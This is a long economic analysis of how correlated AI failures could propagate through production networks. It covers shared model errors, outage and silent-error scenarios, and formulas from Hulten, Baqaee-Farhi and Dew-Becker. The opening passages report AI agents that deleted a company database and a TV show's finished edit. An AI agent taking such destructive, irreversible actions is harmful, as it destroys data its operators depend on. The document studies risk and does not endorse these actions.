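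An AI failure can happen faster than a person could step in. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor erased a company's database in nine seconds.

Altered records are harder to notice than deleted ones. The next person who looks for deleted data will see that it is missing, but an agent that merges the wrong customer accounts leaves records that look normal, so the error persists unnoticed.

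Firms reverse misbehaviour by restoring a backup, and they lose any data recorded since it was made. A payroll firm that backs up on Sunday and loses its records on Friday has to re-enter a week of timesheets. Sometimes there is nothing left to restore. In October 2026 an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of an entire season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* adds that the agent had access to the production server and that the show could not air.

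In each of these cases one agent damaged one organisation, because an agent usually has access only to the systems of the organisation that uses it. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells protection against such damage, so it has no reason to undercount, and 188 separate accidents do not amount to an economy-wide shock. Misbehaviour could reach many firms if the agent were used by a supplier that keeps records for thousands of clients, or if an update changed how every copy of an agent handles the same routine instruction. The second would be much worse, and none of the cases above came close to it.

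### Why the average is not enough

Suppose 10,000 firms use AI to run their invoicing, and each has a 1 per cent chance of a failure on any given day. On average, 100 firms have a failure each day. If the failures are independent, the daily number stays close to 100. If the firms share models, the average can still be 100, but there may be months with hardly any failures and then a day with thousands.

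Let p be each firm's chance of failing on a given day, n the number of firms, and r the correlation between any two firms' failures. The correlation is 0 when one firm's failure has no bearing on another's, and 1 when the two always fail together. The variance of the share of firms that fail is

Var = p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × r]

The formula follows from counting a firm as 1 on a day when it fails and 0 otherwise. Each firm's value then has variance p(1 − p), and any two firms' values have covariance r × p(1 − p). The variance of the number of failures is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, and dividing it by n² gives the variance of the share of firms that fail. The firms' own variances contribute p(1 − p)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, while the covariances' contribution approaches r × p(1 − p).

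The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the share of firms failing on a given day typically is from the average. With p at 1 per cent and 10,000 firms, it is about 0.1 percentage points when r is 0 and about 5.5 when r is 0.3. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice between two firms, raises it to 1 percentage point. When r is 0.3, the share failing varies as much as it would among three or four independent firms, and if one firm fails, any other firm has a 31 per cent chance of failing on the same day.

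The standard deviation still does not measure how bad the worst day is. The table shows three invented arrangements of the 10,000 firms, all averaging 100 failures a day. The last two have the same correlation.

| Source of the failures | r | Most days | Worst days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own faults | 0 | about 100 firms | about 130 firms, once a year |
| A shared fault that hits 31% of firms at a time | 0.3 | none | about 3,100 firms, 12 days a year |
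| A shared fault that hits every firm, plus firms' own faults | 0.3 | about 70 firms | all 10,000, once a year |

If 100 of 10,000 payroll firms fail on the same day, their clients can look for help from the other 9,900, but if all 10,000 fail, nobody has spare clerks to lend. An analyst who knows p and r therefore still needs to know what the shared fault is and which firms would escape it.

For outages, market shares give a rough value of r. If firms fail only when their provider does, and providers fail independently, then the failures of two firms have a correlation of 1 if they use the same provider and 0 if they do not. The average over all pairs is therefore the chance that two randomly chosen firms share a provider, which equals the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index divided by 10,000. The index of about 1,150 that Akimitsu calculated for leading models gives an r of roughly 0.12 and a standard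 deviation of 3.4 per cent. An r of 0.3 would require an index of 3,000, which is possible within one industry in one country, or providers that share weaknesses, such as reliance on the same cloud.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Market shares are a poor guide to how many firms a silent error could affect, because models from rival companies may make the same mistakes. Economists and computer scientists call this problem algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming, where one disease can ruin a region that has planted a single crop.

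*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) makes the founding argument, using a model of firms hiring from one pool of applicants. Each firm may do best by adopting the most accurate ranking algorithm, yet the firms together may make worse hires than if each had relied on its own, less accurate judgement. This can happen because a second firm using the same ranking overlooks the same good candidates as the first, some of whom it might have hired on its own judgement. The harm requires no sudden shock and can occur even when the algorithm works as designed.

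Kleinberg and Raghavan considered a single shared algorithm. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether different language models behave like a single one by comparing multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

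Tests from 2024 and 2026 both found that different models often make the same mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions out of about 12,000 that all 37 of its models got wrong, sometimes with every model choosing the same wrong option. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models answered 84 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 91 per cent for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98 per cent.

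These figures cannot be used directly as r in the formula, because they cover only cases where both models have already failed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) separates two quantities. The first is how often two models are both wrong when at least one is, which belongs in the formula. The second is how often their answers match when both are wrong, which determines whether a firm could catch the error by asking another model.

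Two recent papers come closer to measuring r. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, whereas human forecasters typically show 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting is probably an extreme case, because all three models lacked the same information about the future, while a payroll model is usually given the timesheet. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 models on plain true-or-false statements. In one test, which read the models' judgements from their internal activity, errors correlated at 0.36 within model families and 0.26 between families. The r of 0.3 used above lies between these two values, but it remains a stand-in, because a correlation across test statements may not equal a correlation across firms on a given day.

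The same experiment casts doubt on using one model to check another. Two models from different families both accepted the same false statement 8.9 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than two models from the same family, at 9.8 per cent. A firm that checks its invoices with a second model and reviews only the disagreements would miss the errors that both models accept.

Office work is mostly easy and repetitive, so an analyst also needs to know how consistently a model gets easy tasks right. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find simple, such as counting objects in a picture or following a formatting rule, and asked each question six times. The best five models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When they had to get all four questions in a group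 right four times in a row, they succeeded on 86 per cent of groups. These results overstate the error rate for ordinary work, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during drafting.

On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got wrong only some of the time. The consistent errors matter for the economy as a whole because they occur in every firm that gives the model the same task. Occasional errors affect different firms on different days and largely average out.

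GPT-6.2 Astra, which ranked first, failed all four tries on about 2 per cent of the questions and only some of the tries on another 0.4 per cent, so when it failed a question, it usually failed it every time. GPT-6.2 Sol, which ranked second, was much more erratic. The models also shared weak spots. In one group of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and mostly solved the other three. Many wrong answers would be hard to spot, because in 40 per cent of the failed cases the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element.

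### Reasons to expect less spread

Firms usually add their own instructions, data and software to a model, and there is some evidence that this makes errors less likely to coincide across firms. Kelly and colleagues found that when a model failed one of four questions testing the same skill, it was only slightly more likely to fail the others. If renaming a customer or reordering a sentence is enough to change which questions a model gets wrong, then the same model will often make different mistakes at two firms that word their instructions differently.

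But software vendors do much of the customising, once for all their clients. Some inputs are also the same everywhere. When a government changes a tax rate, every payroll firm has to apply the same new rule from the same date, so a model that misreads the rule will make the same mistake at every firm using it.

People also review much of what AI produces, since most American firms that use it do so only to assist their workers. A human reviewer is probably a better check than a second model, because people and models find different things hard. Across 19 kinds of question, Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do well where people did worst, and the reverse. People were good at counting objects, for example, and poor at multi-step deduction. Human review becomes less reliable as volume grows, because a clerk who may catch an error of a few cents when reading 40 invoices carefully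 will mostly click through 4,000 without checking them.

One objection is that models often give similar answers because the answers are right, which is no more a systemic risk than two competent accountants agreeing. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, so correct agreement can't explain their result. The objection still applies to the trend. Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for how often two models err together. If each model is wrong 10 per cent of the time and their errors correlate at 0.3, both are wrong 3.7 per cent of the time. If better models are wrong only 2 per cent of the time but their errors correlate at 0.6, both are wrong 1.2 per cent of the time. Shared mistakes would be much rarer, but the second model would share 61 per cent of the first one's mistakes, up from 37 per cent, so checking one against the other would catch a smaller fraction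 of them.

Some theorists also doubt that monoculture does much harm overall. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the welfare a hiring market can lose when employers follow shared advice, and concludes that the danger does not seem grave in the kind of market it models. Individuals may still suffer, though. When Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each screened applicants with a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. If each firm had picked its quarter independently at random, the figure would be about 0.3 per cent.

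Hiring is a forgiving case for anyone interested in GDP, though, because a job that one applicant fails to get goes to another. If the payroll firms of a country all fail on the same Friday, no other group of firms gains the work. (Share trading is less forgiving still, since programs that all sell at once push the price down.)

### Two scenarios

Estimating a loss requires specific numbers, so the rest of this assessment uses two invented scenarios, set in the illustrative country with a GDP of 100.

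| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of failure | Outage | Silent error |
| Start | An AI service stops | A faulty model update |
| Reach | Half of an AI-dependent input worth 5% of GDP | The same error in 5% of invoices |
| Noticed | Within minutes | After 15 working days |
| Duration | 3 working days | 15 working days of wrong output, then corrections |
| Reversal | Service returns and firms clear the backlog | The provider withdraws the update and firms correct each invoice |

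This report does not treat misbehaviour as a separate scenario. If a payroll firm's agent deletes the firm's records, its clients face something like Scenario A with a slower recovery, or something like Scenario B if the agent alters the records instead.

In Scenario A, the input is business services, with sales of 5 a year, or 0.02 per working day. Losing half of it for three days removes services worth 0.03. This figure excludes any other production that stops for lack of those services.

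The scenario is severe by present standards. For half the sector's output to stop, the four shares from the previous stage (adoption, the AI's part of the work, the part that stops without it, and reliance on the failed provider) must multiply to 50 per cent, which requires an average of about 84 per cent each. The invented figures used earlier gave only 10 per cent. Three working days, from Monday morning to Wednesday evening, is also more than three times as long as OpenAI's outage of June 2025. A typical technical fault would probably end sooner. Repairing a data centre after a fire might take longer, and so might reversing a government order, since ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for four weeks in 2023.

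Scenario B requires less dependence on AI but more bad luck. The error could reach 5 per cent of invoices if, for example, the software that produces a quarter of them used the faulty model and one in five of those invoices contained whatever triggers the error. Firms in the illustrative country sell 45 a year to one another. Over 15 working days they would invoice 2.7 of that, and about 0.135 would be on wrong invoices if those are of average size. This is the face value of the bills, not a loss, because a buyer who has overpaid can ask for the money back. The cost comes from finding the errors, correcting them, and undoing decisions firms made because of them.

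Fifteen working days is three weeks, half as long as the complaints about Claude Code lasted. Invoices, unlike computer code, go to someone who has a reason to check them. If every faulty bill were 20 per cent too high, customers would call the first morning. Scenario B therefore requires an error small enough for customers to miss, such as sales tax charged on a delivery fee that should be exempt. A customer who receives 100 invoices a week would have about 15 faulty ones and 285 correct ones by the end of the third week.

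## Estimating the lost output

In Scenario A, half of an AI-dependent input worth 5 per cent of GDP disappears for three working days. Hulten's rule gives a first estimate from the sales share alone. Output falls to 0.5^0.05, or 96.6 per cent of normal, a loss of 3.4 per cent for as long as the failure lasts. The missing services are worth only 2.5 per cent of output at their usual price. The rule gives a larger loss because it works in logarithms, so each further service lost reduces output by more than the one before.

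The rule would also give a loss of 3.4 per cent for any other input with the same sales. Baqaee and Farhi raised this objection using the examples of Walmart and electricity, then worked out the part of the loss that the sales share misses.

### Complements and substitutes

Hulten's rule takes no account of how easily buyers can replace an input. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution (s). If payroll services become 10 per cent more expensive relative to everything else, and firms cut their relative use of them by 5 per cent, s is 0.5. Inputs are complements if s is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. Two brands of payroll software are substitutes, while a kitchen and a card terminal are complements, because a restaurant that has lost one gains little from having more of the other.

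As Baqaee and Farhi show, the first correction to Hulten's rule depends on how the sector's sales share moves as the shock grows. For an input whose producers cannot take on extra workers, the corrected estimate is

log Y ≈ λ log A + ½ λ(1 − λ)(1 − 1/s)(log A)²

Here Y is output as a fraction of normal, A is the fraction of the input left, and λ is the sales share before the failure. The first term is Hulten's rule. The second term is zero when s is 1, a common assumption in economic models because it simplifies the mathematics. When s is below 1, the second term is negative, so it enlarges every loss and shrinks every gain. When s is above 1, it does the reverse.

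The correction reflects how buyers' spending shifts with scarcity. When a complement becomes scarce, its price rises by a larger percentage than its quantity falls, so buyers spend more on it. Its share of sales rises, and each further unit lost does more harm than the one before. When a substitute becomes scarce, buyers switch to alternatives and its share falls.

For a failure as large as Scenario A, the analyst can skip the approximation and use the whole formula:

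Y = [0.05 × A^((s−1)/s) + 0.95]^(s/(s−1))

The 0.05 stands for business services and the 0.95 for everything else. The formula follows from a more general result in Baqaee and Farhi, and is exact for the toy country if every buyer there has the same s and nobody can move into the service firms to make up the shortfall. Households cannot avoid the problem by switching from restaurant meals to packaged food, because business services make up 5 per cent of the cost of both. The table gives the percentage of output lost while the failure lasts.

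| Input left | s = 2 | s = 1 (Hulten) | s = 0.5 | s = 0.2 | s close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 20 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3.4 | 4.8 | 13.1 | 50 |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10.9 | 31 | 79 | 90 |

If four fifths of the input remains, any value of the elasticity s between 0.2 and 2 gives a loss of 1 to 2 per cent, and Hulten's rule is accurate enough. If only a tenth remains, the same range of s gives losses of 7 to 79 per cent. The last column shows the upper bound that Elliott and Jackson describe for shortages. The elasticity determines where the true loss falls between Hulten's estimate and that bound.

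If s = 0.2 and half the services are lost, the formula implies that the services' share of GDP rises from 5 to 46 per cent and their price to about 16 times its normal level. No payroll firm will charge that much for three days, because its contracts fix the fee. The price measures what one more unit of the service would be worth to a client who has run short.

Extra services raise output much less than missing services lower it. At the same s, a country loses 13.1 per cent of its output if its services fall by half, and gains 1 per cent if they rise by half. Baqaee and Farhi found a similar imbalance when they simulated 88 American industries with shocks that were good as often as bad. Complementarity lowered average output by about 0.2 per cent with shocks of the size seen over one year, and by 1.3 per cent with shocks of the size seen over four years.

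Three working days are about 4.8 per cent of a quarter. Scenario A therefore reduces quarterly GDP by 0.16 per cent by Hulten's rule, 0.23 per cent if s is 0.5, and 0.63 per cent if s is 0.2. The loss reaches the 0.5 per cent threshold when s is about 0.23 or lower, before subtracting any work that firms catch up on afterwards. Baqaee and Farhi use 0.5 between a firm's workers and its purchased inputs, and 0.001 among the purchased inputs, so the values in the table are not extreme.

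### Whether other people can step in

The table holds the service firms' workforce fixed. Suppose instead that an AI failure halves those firms' productivity and other workers can join them immediately. Services that took 5 of every 100 workers now take 10, so the country needs 105 workers to produce what 100 produced before. Output falls to 100/105 of normal, a loss of 4.8 per cent, even if nothing can replace business services. With the workforce fixed, the same failure would reduce output by 50 per cent.

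Baqaee and Farhi conclude that complements cause a large departure from Hulten's rule only if labour cannot move to the disrupted industry. They consider this assumption more realistic for the short run, because workers are slow to change industries. In an AI outage, the people who could step in are mostly the clerks who used to do the work, and during a three-day outage a payroll firm can use only those it still employs. If service firms keep hiring fewer clerks, as the companies that Anthropic interviewed were doing, the cost of an outage will move from the low estimate towards the high one.

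The formula also understates the loss from a real outage because it spreads the remaining input evenly, so that every firm keeps operating with half its usual supply. In their main results, Baqaee and Farhi similarly let purchased inputs move freely between buyers, and they report that costs of moving them make large shocks worse. Suppliers can redirect oil to the buyers who need it most, but when a payroll provider fails, its clients cannot use part of another firm's payroll run.

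In practice, some firms would have no service and others would have all of it. When s is below 1, the formula implies that a firm with none of the service produces nothing. If the firms that make half of the country's output lost their service completely, and nobody else could make up their production, the country would lose half its output. This greatly overstates the loss for payroll, since a restaurant can open without it for a few days. The formula is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a firm loses an administrative service completely.

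### The oil shocks of the 1970s

Economists can use oil to test how much the correction matters, because the change in its sales share is on record. The price of crude rose from $3.50 a barrel in 1972 to $31 in 1979, after OPEC twice restricted supply. Over the same years, spending on crude rose from 1.8 to 7.6 per cent of world GDP. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that by 1980 oil production was 13 per cent below its trend.

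Hulten's rule multiplies the 13 per cent shock by the original share of 1.8 per cent, which gives a loss of 0.23 per cent of world output. The corrected estimate uses the average of the shares before and after the shock, 4.7 per cent, and gives 0.61 per cent. The working paper and the published article give the same two figures, but an earlier draft by Baqaee and Farhi gave 0.7 and 2.4 per cent, so neither figure is precise. The size of the shock is the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody observes it directly. For these shares, the ratio between the two estimates is about 2.6 whatever the size of the shock.

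Both estimates also leave out the investment and working hours that the shocks discouraged, so Baqaee and Farhi expect the true loss to have been larger.

This method works only after the event, because the analyst must observe how far the share rose. Before an AI failure, the analyst has to assume a value of s instead.

In the simulated American economy, oil and gas had roughly the same sales as retail trade, and small shocks to either had about the same effect. A large fall in productivity did far more damage in oil and gas than in retail, where the loss stayed close to Hulten's estimate. Nearly every industry uses oil, so households cannot avoid it by changing what they buy. The oil industry also buys few inputs, so it cannot raise production much by buying more of them.

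The ranking of sectors by their effect on total output can change with the size of the shock. Construction is larger than oil and gas and has a greater effect when the shock is small, but Baqaee and Farhi found that oil has a greater effect after a very large negative shock. A ministry that ranks critical sectors by sales may therefore have them in the wrong order for the worst failures.

### One firm or a whole sector

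The most important finding in this research for AI is that Hulten's rule overstates the loss when one firm fails and understates it when a whole sector fails. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within a sector are mostly substitutes for one another, while sectors are mostly complements. If one payroll firm fails, its rivals can take over some of its work, but if all payroll firms fail, clients have no other provider to use.

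Suppose ten equal firms supply all the business services in the toy country, and each loses half its output on one day a year. If s between business services and everything else is 0.2, the loss depends on whether the firms all fail on the same day.

| | Services available | Loss on each such day | Loss over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten separate days | 95% | 0.28% of a day's output | 2.8% of a day's output |
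| The same day | 50% | 13.1% of a day's output | 13.1% of a day's output |

Both cases remove the same quantity of services, but the joint failure reduces output by almost five times as much. Under Hulten's rule, the estimated losses would be much closer, at 2.6 and 3.4 per cent. The example also assumes that the working firms cannot take on extra clients. If they could, the separate failures would cause almost no loss, but the loss from the joint failure would still be 13.1 per cent.

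Ten payroll firms that rent the same model behave like a single supplier when that model fails. The analyst therefore needs the earlier evidence on shared providers to decide which row of the table applies.

### Failures at the same time

Hulten's rule adds up the effects of shocks to several sectors, but Baqaee and Farhi show that larger shocks interact. The loss from two failures on the same day therefore generally differs from the sum of the losses each would cause alone.

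Suppose payroll and card payments are each worth 5 per cent of GDP, and a fault halves both. With s at 0.2, either failure alone would reduce GDP by 13.1 per cent. Both together would reduce it by 20.5 per cent, less than the 26.1 per cent obtained by adding the two losses. The losses overlap because a restaurant that has closed because it cannot take card payments loses little more when its payroll fails too.

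When suppliers could have covered for one another, losing them together does more damage than the sum of losing each alone. If two payroll firms split the market equally and one of them loses half its output, the country loses 2.5 per cent of its output. If both do, it loses 13.1 per cent, more than five times as much. A shared model is therefore most dangerous when it serves all the suppliers of one essential service. It is less dangerous when it serves a few firms in each of many industries, because their customers can still turn to competitors.

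A fault that slowed every industry equally would create no bottleneck. For example, if all office workers lost their AI assistants and worked slightly slower, no input would become scarce relative to the others. Baqaee and Farhi find that in this case the only departure from Hulten's rule comes from changes in how heavily firms rely on one another's products. The simple estimate may be good enough here.

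### When the loss is very large

The correction to Hulten's rule is itself an approximation. With a tenth of the input left and s at 0.2, it gives a loss of 46 per cent, while the full formula gives 79 per cent. *Tail Risk in Production Networks* (Dew-Becker, 2023) instead works out how GDP responds as a shock to one sector becomes arbitrarily large.

As an input becomes scarcer, a sector whose inputs are complements spends a growing share of its budget on it, until that input alone determines how the sector's costs change. If the sector's inputs are substitutes, the share shrinks and the shock does not spread further. In the limit, the analyst needs to know only which sectors use the input and whether they can replace it, meaning whether s is above or below 1. The exact value of s and the amount each sector normally spends on the input no longer matter.

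The tail elasticity of a sector is the percentage by which GDP falls for each further 1 per cent fall in the sector's output, once the shock is very large. If all inputs are complements, Dew-Becker shows that it equals

δᵢ = Σⱼ βⱼ × α^d(i,j)

Here βⱼ is the share of final spending that goes to sector j, α is the share of a sector's costs that goes to purchased inputs, and d(i,j) is the number of steps in the shortest supply chain from sector i to sector j. Each step multiplies the effect by α because the rest of a sector's costs are wages.

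In the toy country α differs between sectors. Purchased inputs are 5 per cent of the food makers' costs and 52.5 per cent of the restaurants', and both sectors buy business services directly. Households spend 20 on food and 80 on meals, so the tail elasticity of business services is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.525 = 0.43. Their sales share, which measures the effect of a small shock, is 0.05. The tail elasticity calculation does not use the amount the restaurants spend on business services, which is 2 out of every 80. The result would still be 0.43 if they spent half as much on services and the difference on food.

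This is milder than the formula used for Scenario A, in which each further 1 per cent lost eventually reduces GDP by 1 per cent. Dew-Becker sets the elasticity of substitution between labour and purchased inputs at 1, so workers can partly make up for missing services.

Dew-Becker also bounds the tail elasticity without tracing every chain, by adding up the shares of final spending that go to sectors that buy the input directly. If that total is half, and purchased inputs are half of every sector's costs, the tail elasticity of a service that households never buy lies between 0.25 and 0.375. If every sector buys the service directly, the elasticity is 0.5.

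The same reasoning applies to competing AI models. In Dew-Becker's example, if iron and steel can replace each other in every use, neither affects GDP in the limit when it fails alone. Likewise, a model that every client could swap for another would have a tail elasticity of zero, however large its sales. If some clients have not prepared a switch, the supply chains that run through them count in full toward its tail elasticity. Substitution also gives no protection if both models fail together.

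### Which American sectors matter most

To apply the theory, Dew-Becker used the 2012 American input-output tables, which divide private business into 379 sectors, and assumed that all inputs were complements. The correlation between a sector's importance in small shocks and its importance in very large ones was only 0.20. In the paper's introduction, a similar comparison using sales shares gives a correlation of about 0.6, but even that makes sales a weak guide to the worst cases.

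Hospitals are among the largest sectors by sales, but their tail elasticity is only 0.06 because they sell almost entirely to final users. Petroleum refineries have a tail elasticity of 0.40. The highest values are near 0.5, and 21 sectors are within 20% of the maximum, whereas only two are that close for small shocks.

Electricity ranks first, trucking second, legal services third, accounting (which in these tables includes bookkeeping and payroll) fifth, and banks seventh. All of these sell to nearly every other sector, and none has an obvious replacement. The professional and financial services on this list are also among the sectors that use AI most.

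The high rank of legal services is hard to believe at first. Dew-Becker argues that business relies on contracts and property rights, so output would fall a great deal if legal services became unavailable. This is convincing for a collapse lasting a year but much less so for one lasting three days, when most firms would not notice that their lawyers had stopped work. The ranking identifies services that nearly everyone uses, but the analyst still has to work out how soon losing each one would stop production.

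The study could also miss dependence on AI. It records a link only if an input makes up at least 0.5 per cent of a sector's purchases. Dew-Becker chose this cut-off partly to keep almost every sector from looking essential, and reports that other cut-offs give similar results. But if a sector spent 0.3 per cent of its purchasing budget on rented AI models that approved all its invoices, the study would record no link.

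A sector's sales can understate how much the economy depends on it. The American computer equipment industry's sales rose from about 3 per cent of GDP in 1963 to a peak of about 7 per cent around 2000, then fell almost to their 1963 share by 2020. Over the same period, the proportion of sectors buying computers as an input rose from 30 to 55 per cent, so a supply failure would now hurt far more industries. AI could follow the same path if its prices keep falling while more industries come to depend on it.

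### AI as a new input

Dew-Becker also finds that when firms start using a new input, the economy becomes less vulnerable to very large shocks if the input can replace others, and more vulnerable if it complements them. In the second case, small shocks can still start to matter less, because each input has a smaller share and ordinary ups and downs tend to average out. But firms now need one more thing that could fail. Electricity, for example, has made countries far richer but also exposed them to power cuts.

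The effect of a very large shock can also jump when spending on the new input rises from zero to a small amount, because that spending creates a new link. The effect of small shocks changes only slightly.

An invented payroll firm shows how this applies to AI. At first its clerks do all the work, so output falls by 10 per cent when a tenth of them are off sick. The firm then gives half the work to a model, and the two halves are complements (s = 0.2). The same absence now reduces output by only 5.7 per cent. But if the model loses nine tenths of its capacity, output falls by 88 per cent, a risk the firm did not face before it used the model. If the clerks could easily do the model's share (s = 5), the same failure would reduce output by about 50 per cent, and by less if they worked overtime.

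While a firm's employees still know how to do the job, AI is closer to a substitute for their effort, so the firm has two ways to get the work done. AI becomes a complement if the firm stops replacing people who leave.

Dew-Becker does not model this last step, since the paper holds each sector's elasticity fixed and lets workers move freely. The step matters because the elasticity is higher when a manager is planning a department than during an outage. A manager choosing between hiring clerks and renting a model will switch if one becomes a little cheaper, so the two look like close substitutes. Once the department has no clerks, the firm cannot quickly reverse that choice. An analyst who estimates s from how firms respond to AI prices over several years will therefore set it too high for a short failure.

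### How far to trust the estimates

These models assume frictionless markets, in which prices adjust at once, scarce inputs go where they are worth most, and no firm goes bankrupt during the disruption. Baqaee and Farhi acknowledge that in less efficient markets, effects they treat as small corrections can be as large as the main estimate. Both papers also work with quantities, so they can represent an outage more easily than a silent error. When a service is delivered but contains errors, the analyst has to guess how much the errors reduce customers' productivity.

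The *Supplement to "Tail Risk in Production Networks"* (Dew-Becker, 2023) shows that the result for large shocks holds even if workers cannot move between sectors. In an example with 30 equal sectors and s at 0.1, a fall of about 30 per cent in one sector's productivity brings the economy close to the limit if workers cannot move, but it takes a much larger fall if they can. The fall must also be larger when the sector is small or s is closer to 1.

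In Scenario A, the change happens roughly where the straight line that describes very large losses meets normal output. The line reaches that point after 95 per cent of the input has gone if s is 0.5, 53 per cent if s is 0.2, and 28 per cent if s is 0.1.

During 2020, American spending on air travel fell by 96 per cent, and spending on restaurants and hotels fell by 40 per cent. Dew-Becker treats the restaurant closures as evidence that a country can avoid catastrophe even when it loses much of a sector that sells mainly to households. There are fewer precedents for losses this large in a service that every firm buys.

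Scenario A removes 50 per cent of the input, which at s = 0.2 is slightly too small a shock for the large-shock result to apply. Hulten's rule underestimates the lost output from a shock of this size, and the tail elasticity would also mislead because it describes only the losses from larger shocks. The full formula covers this intermediate range, but its estimate rises from 4.8 to 13.1 per cent as s falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

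## Following the failure through its first days and weeks

Under the full formula, Scenario A's daily loss is between 3.4 and 13.1 per cent of output, depending on how easily buyers can replace the missing service. Replacement gets easier with time. A payroll firm's clients can't find another provider on the first morning of an outage, but most of them could within six months. The usual economic models compare one settled state of the economy with another, but a three-day outage ends before the economy has settled.

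### When nobody can adjust

Elliott and Jackson give two figures for the integrated circuit market, $250 billion for the first weeks, when the missing circuits can't be produced at any price, and $25 billion for after chip makers and their customers have had time to adjust.

In Elliott and Jackson's short-run model, firms can't adjust at all, whether by finding new suppliers or by changing how they make things. A supplier that runs short gives each customer the same percentage of its usual order. The calculation starts by cutting the failed producer's output. It then works out how much each customer can still make with its scarcest input, cuts that customer's own deliveries in proportion, and repeats these steps down the supply chain until nothing changes. Where supply chains loop back on themselves, the calculation may never quite stop, but the cuts shrink and the figures converge.

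In the toy country, Scenario A halves business services, so the food makers produce half as much food. Restaurants receive half their usual services and half their usual food, and they serve half as many meals because the two shortages overlap. Households get half of everything. At that rate, three working days would reduce the quarter's GDP by 2.4 per cent, almost five times the threshold for an economy-wide shock.

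Elliott and Jackson argue that economists can't get the same answer by setting the elasticity very low in a standard model. Their example is a pandemic that shuts the producers of some input for three months. A standard model treats this as a 25 per cent fall in the producers' productivity over the year and lets them hire workers from elsewhere to compensate. In reality the workers are at home, and up to a quarter of the year's downstream production is lost. The toy country's losses differ for the same reason, at 4.8 per cent if other workers can join the service firms at once and 50 per cent if they can't.

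The short-run model fits an AI outage in one respect, since no amount of money can restore the AI system the same afternoon. But it also assumes, less realistically, that a factory needs payroll processing as much as it needs steel.

### Which inputs a firm cannot do without

Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues faced this problem in the spring of 2020, when they tried to forecast how the lockdown would affect the British economy. In *Production networks and epidemic spreading* (2020), they point out that a model in which every input is essential would shut down steelmaking when restaurants close, because steel companies buy canteen meals. Models with a single moderate elasticity make the opposite mistake by letting a steelworks replace iron with energy.

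They asked analysts at IHS Markit, a business research company, to rate the inputs of each of 55 industries. The question was whether production could continue for two months without the input, assuming the buyer had no stocks. The analysts called about 15 per cent of the inputs critical and 11 per cent important, and nearly all the rest non-critical. A lack of non-critical inputs does not limit production in the model. For the others, let S be the amount of the input a buyer has and A the amount it needs for each unit of output:

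Critical input: output ≤ S/A

Important input: output ≤ ½ × (S/A + normal output)

An industry that loses half of a critical input therefore makes 50 per cent less. If it loses half of an important input, it makes 25 per cent less, and if it loses all of an important input, it makes 50 per cent less.

In May 2020 the group forecast that British GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5 per cent lower than at the end of 2019. The first official estimate was a fall of 22.1 per cent. The median forecast by other institutions was 16.6 per cent and the Bank of England's was about 30. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) reports that when the group reran the model with the same closures but treated every input as critical, output in the model fell by about 50 per cent.

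The forecast's success supports the ratings less than it seems to. The rerun showed that stricter assumptions about inputs, combined with milder closures, can produce much the same national total. The forecasts for single industries were also mixed. The model put car making at 63 per cent of its normal level over the quarter, but the actual figure was a little above 20 per cent.

An experiment by Pichler and colleagues is directly relevant to how sectors should be ranked. They cut a single industry's capacity by 80 per cent in a model and ran it for a month. When the industry was machinery repair and installation, which makes up less than half a per cent of the economy, total output fell by about half. When it was personal and recreational services, which are more than six times as large, output fell by 6 per cent. Analysts had rated repair critical to 17 of the 55 industries, and personal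 services to only one.

The table gives their ratings for the relevant services, with electricity for comparison. The last column applies the two rules above to a 50% fall in an input and shows the unweighted average across the 55 industries, excluding knock-on effects. Each count includes the industry itself, because the researchers always treated an industry as critical to its own production.

| Input | Critical to | Important to | Non-critical to | Average output lost if half is missing |
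|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and gas | 31 | 3 | 21 | 30% |
| Telecommunications | 26 | 11 | 18 | 29% |
| Administrative services | 16 | 16 | 23 | 22% |
| IT services | 16 | 13 | 26 | 20% |
| Legal and accounting services | 12 | 15 | 28 | 18% |
| Banking | 10 | 19 | 26 | 18% |

These losses are all larger than the 13.1 per cent that the formula gives for Scenario A with an elasticity of 0.2. But they are for a shortage lasting two months, and a company that cannot manage that long without its accountants can usually manage for a few days.

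### Day 1, day 5 and day 20

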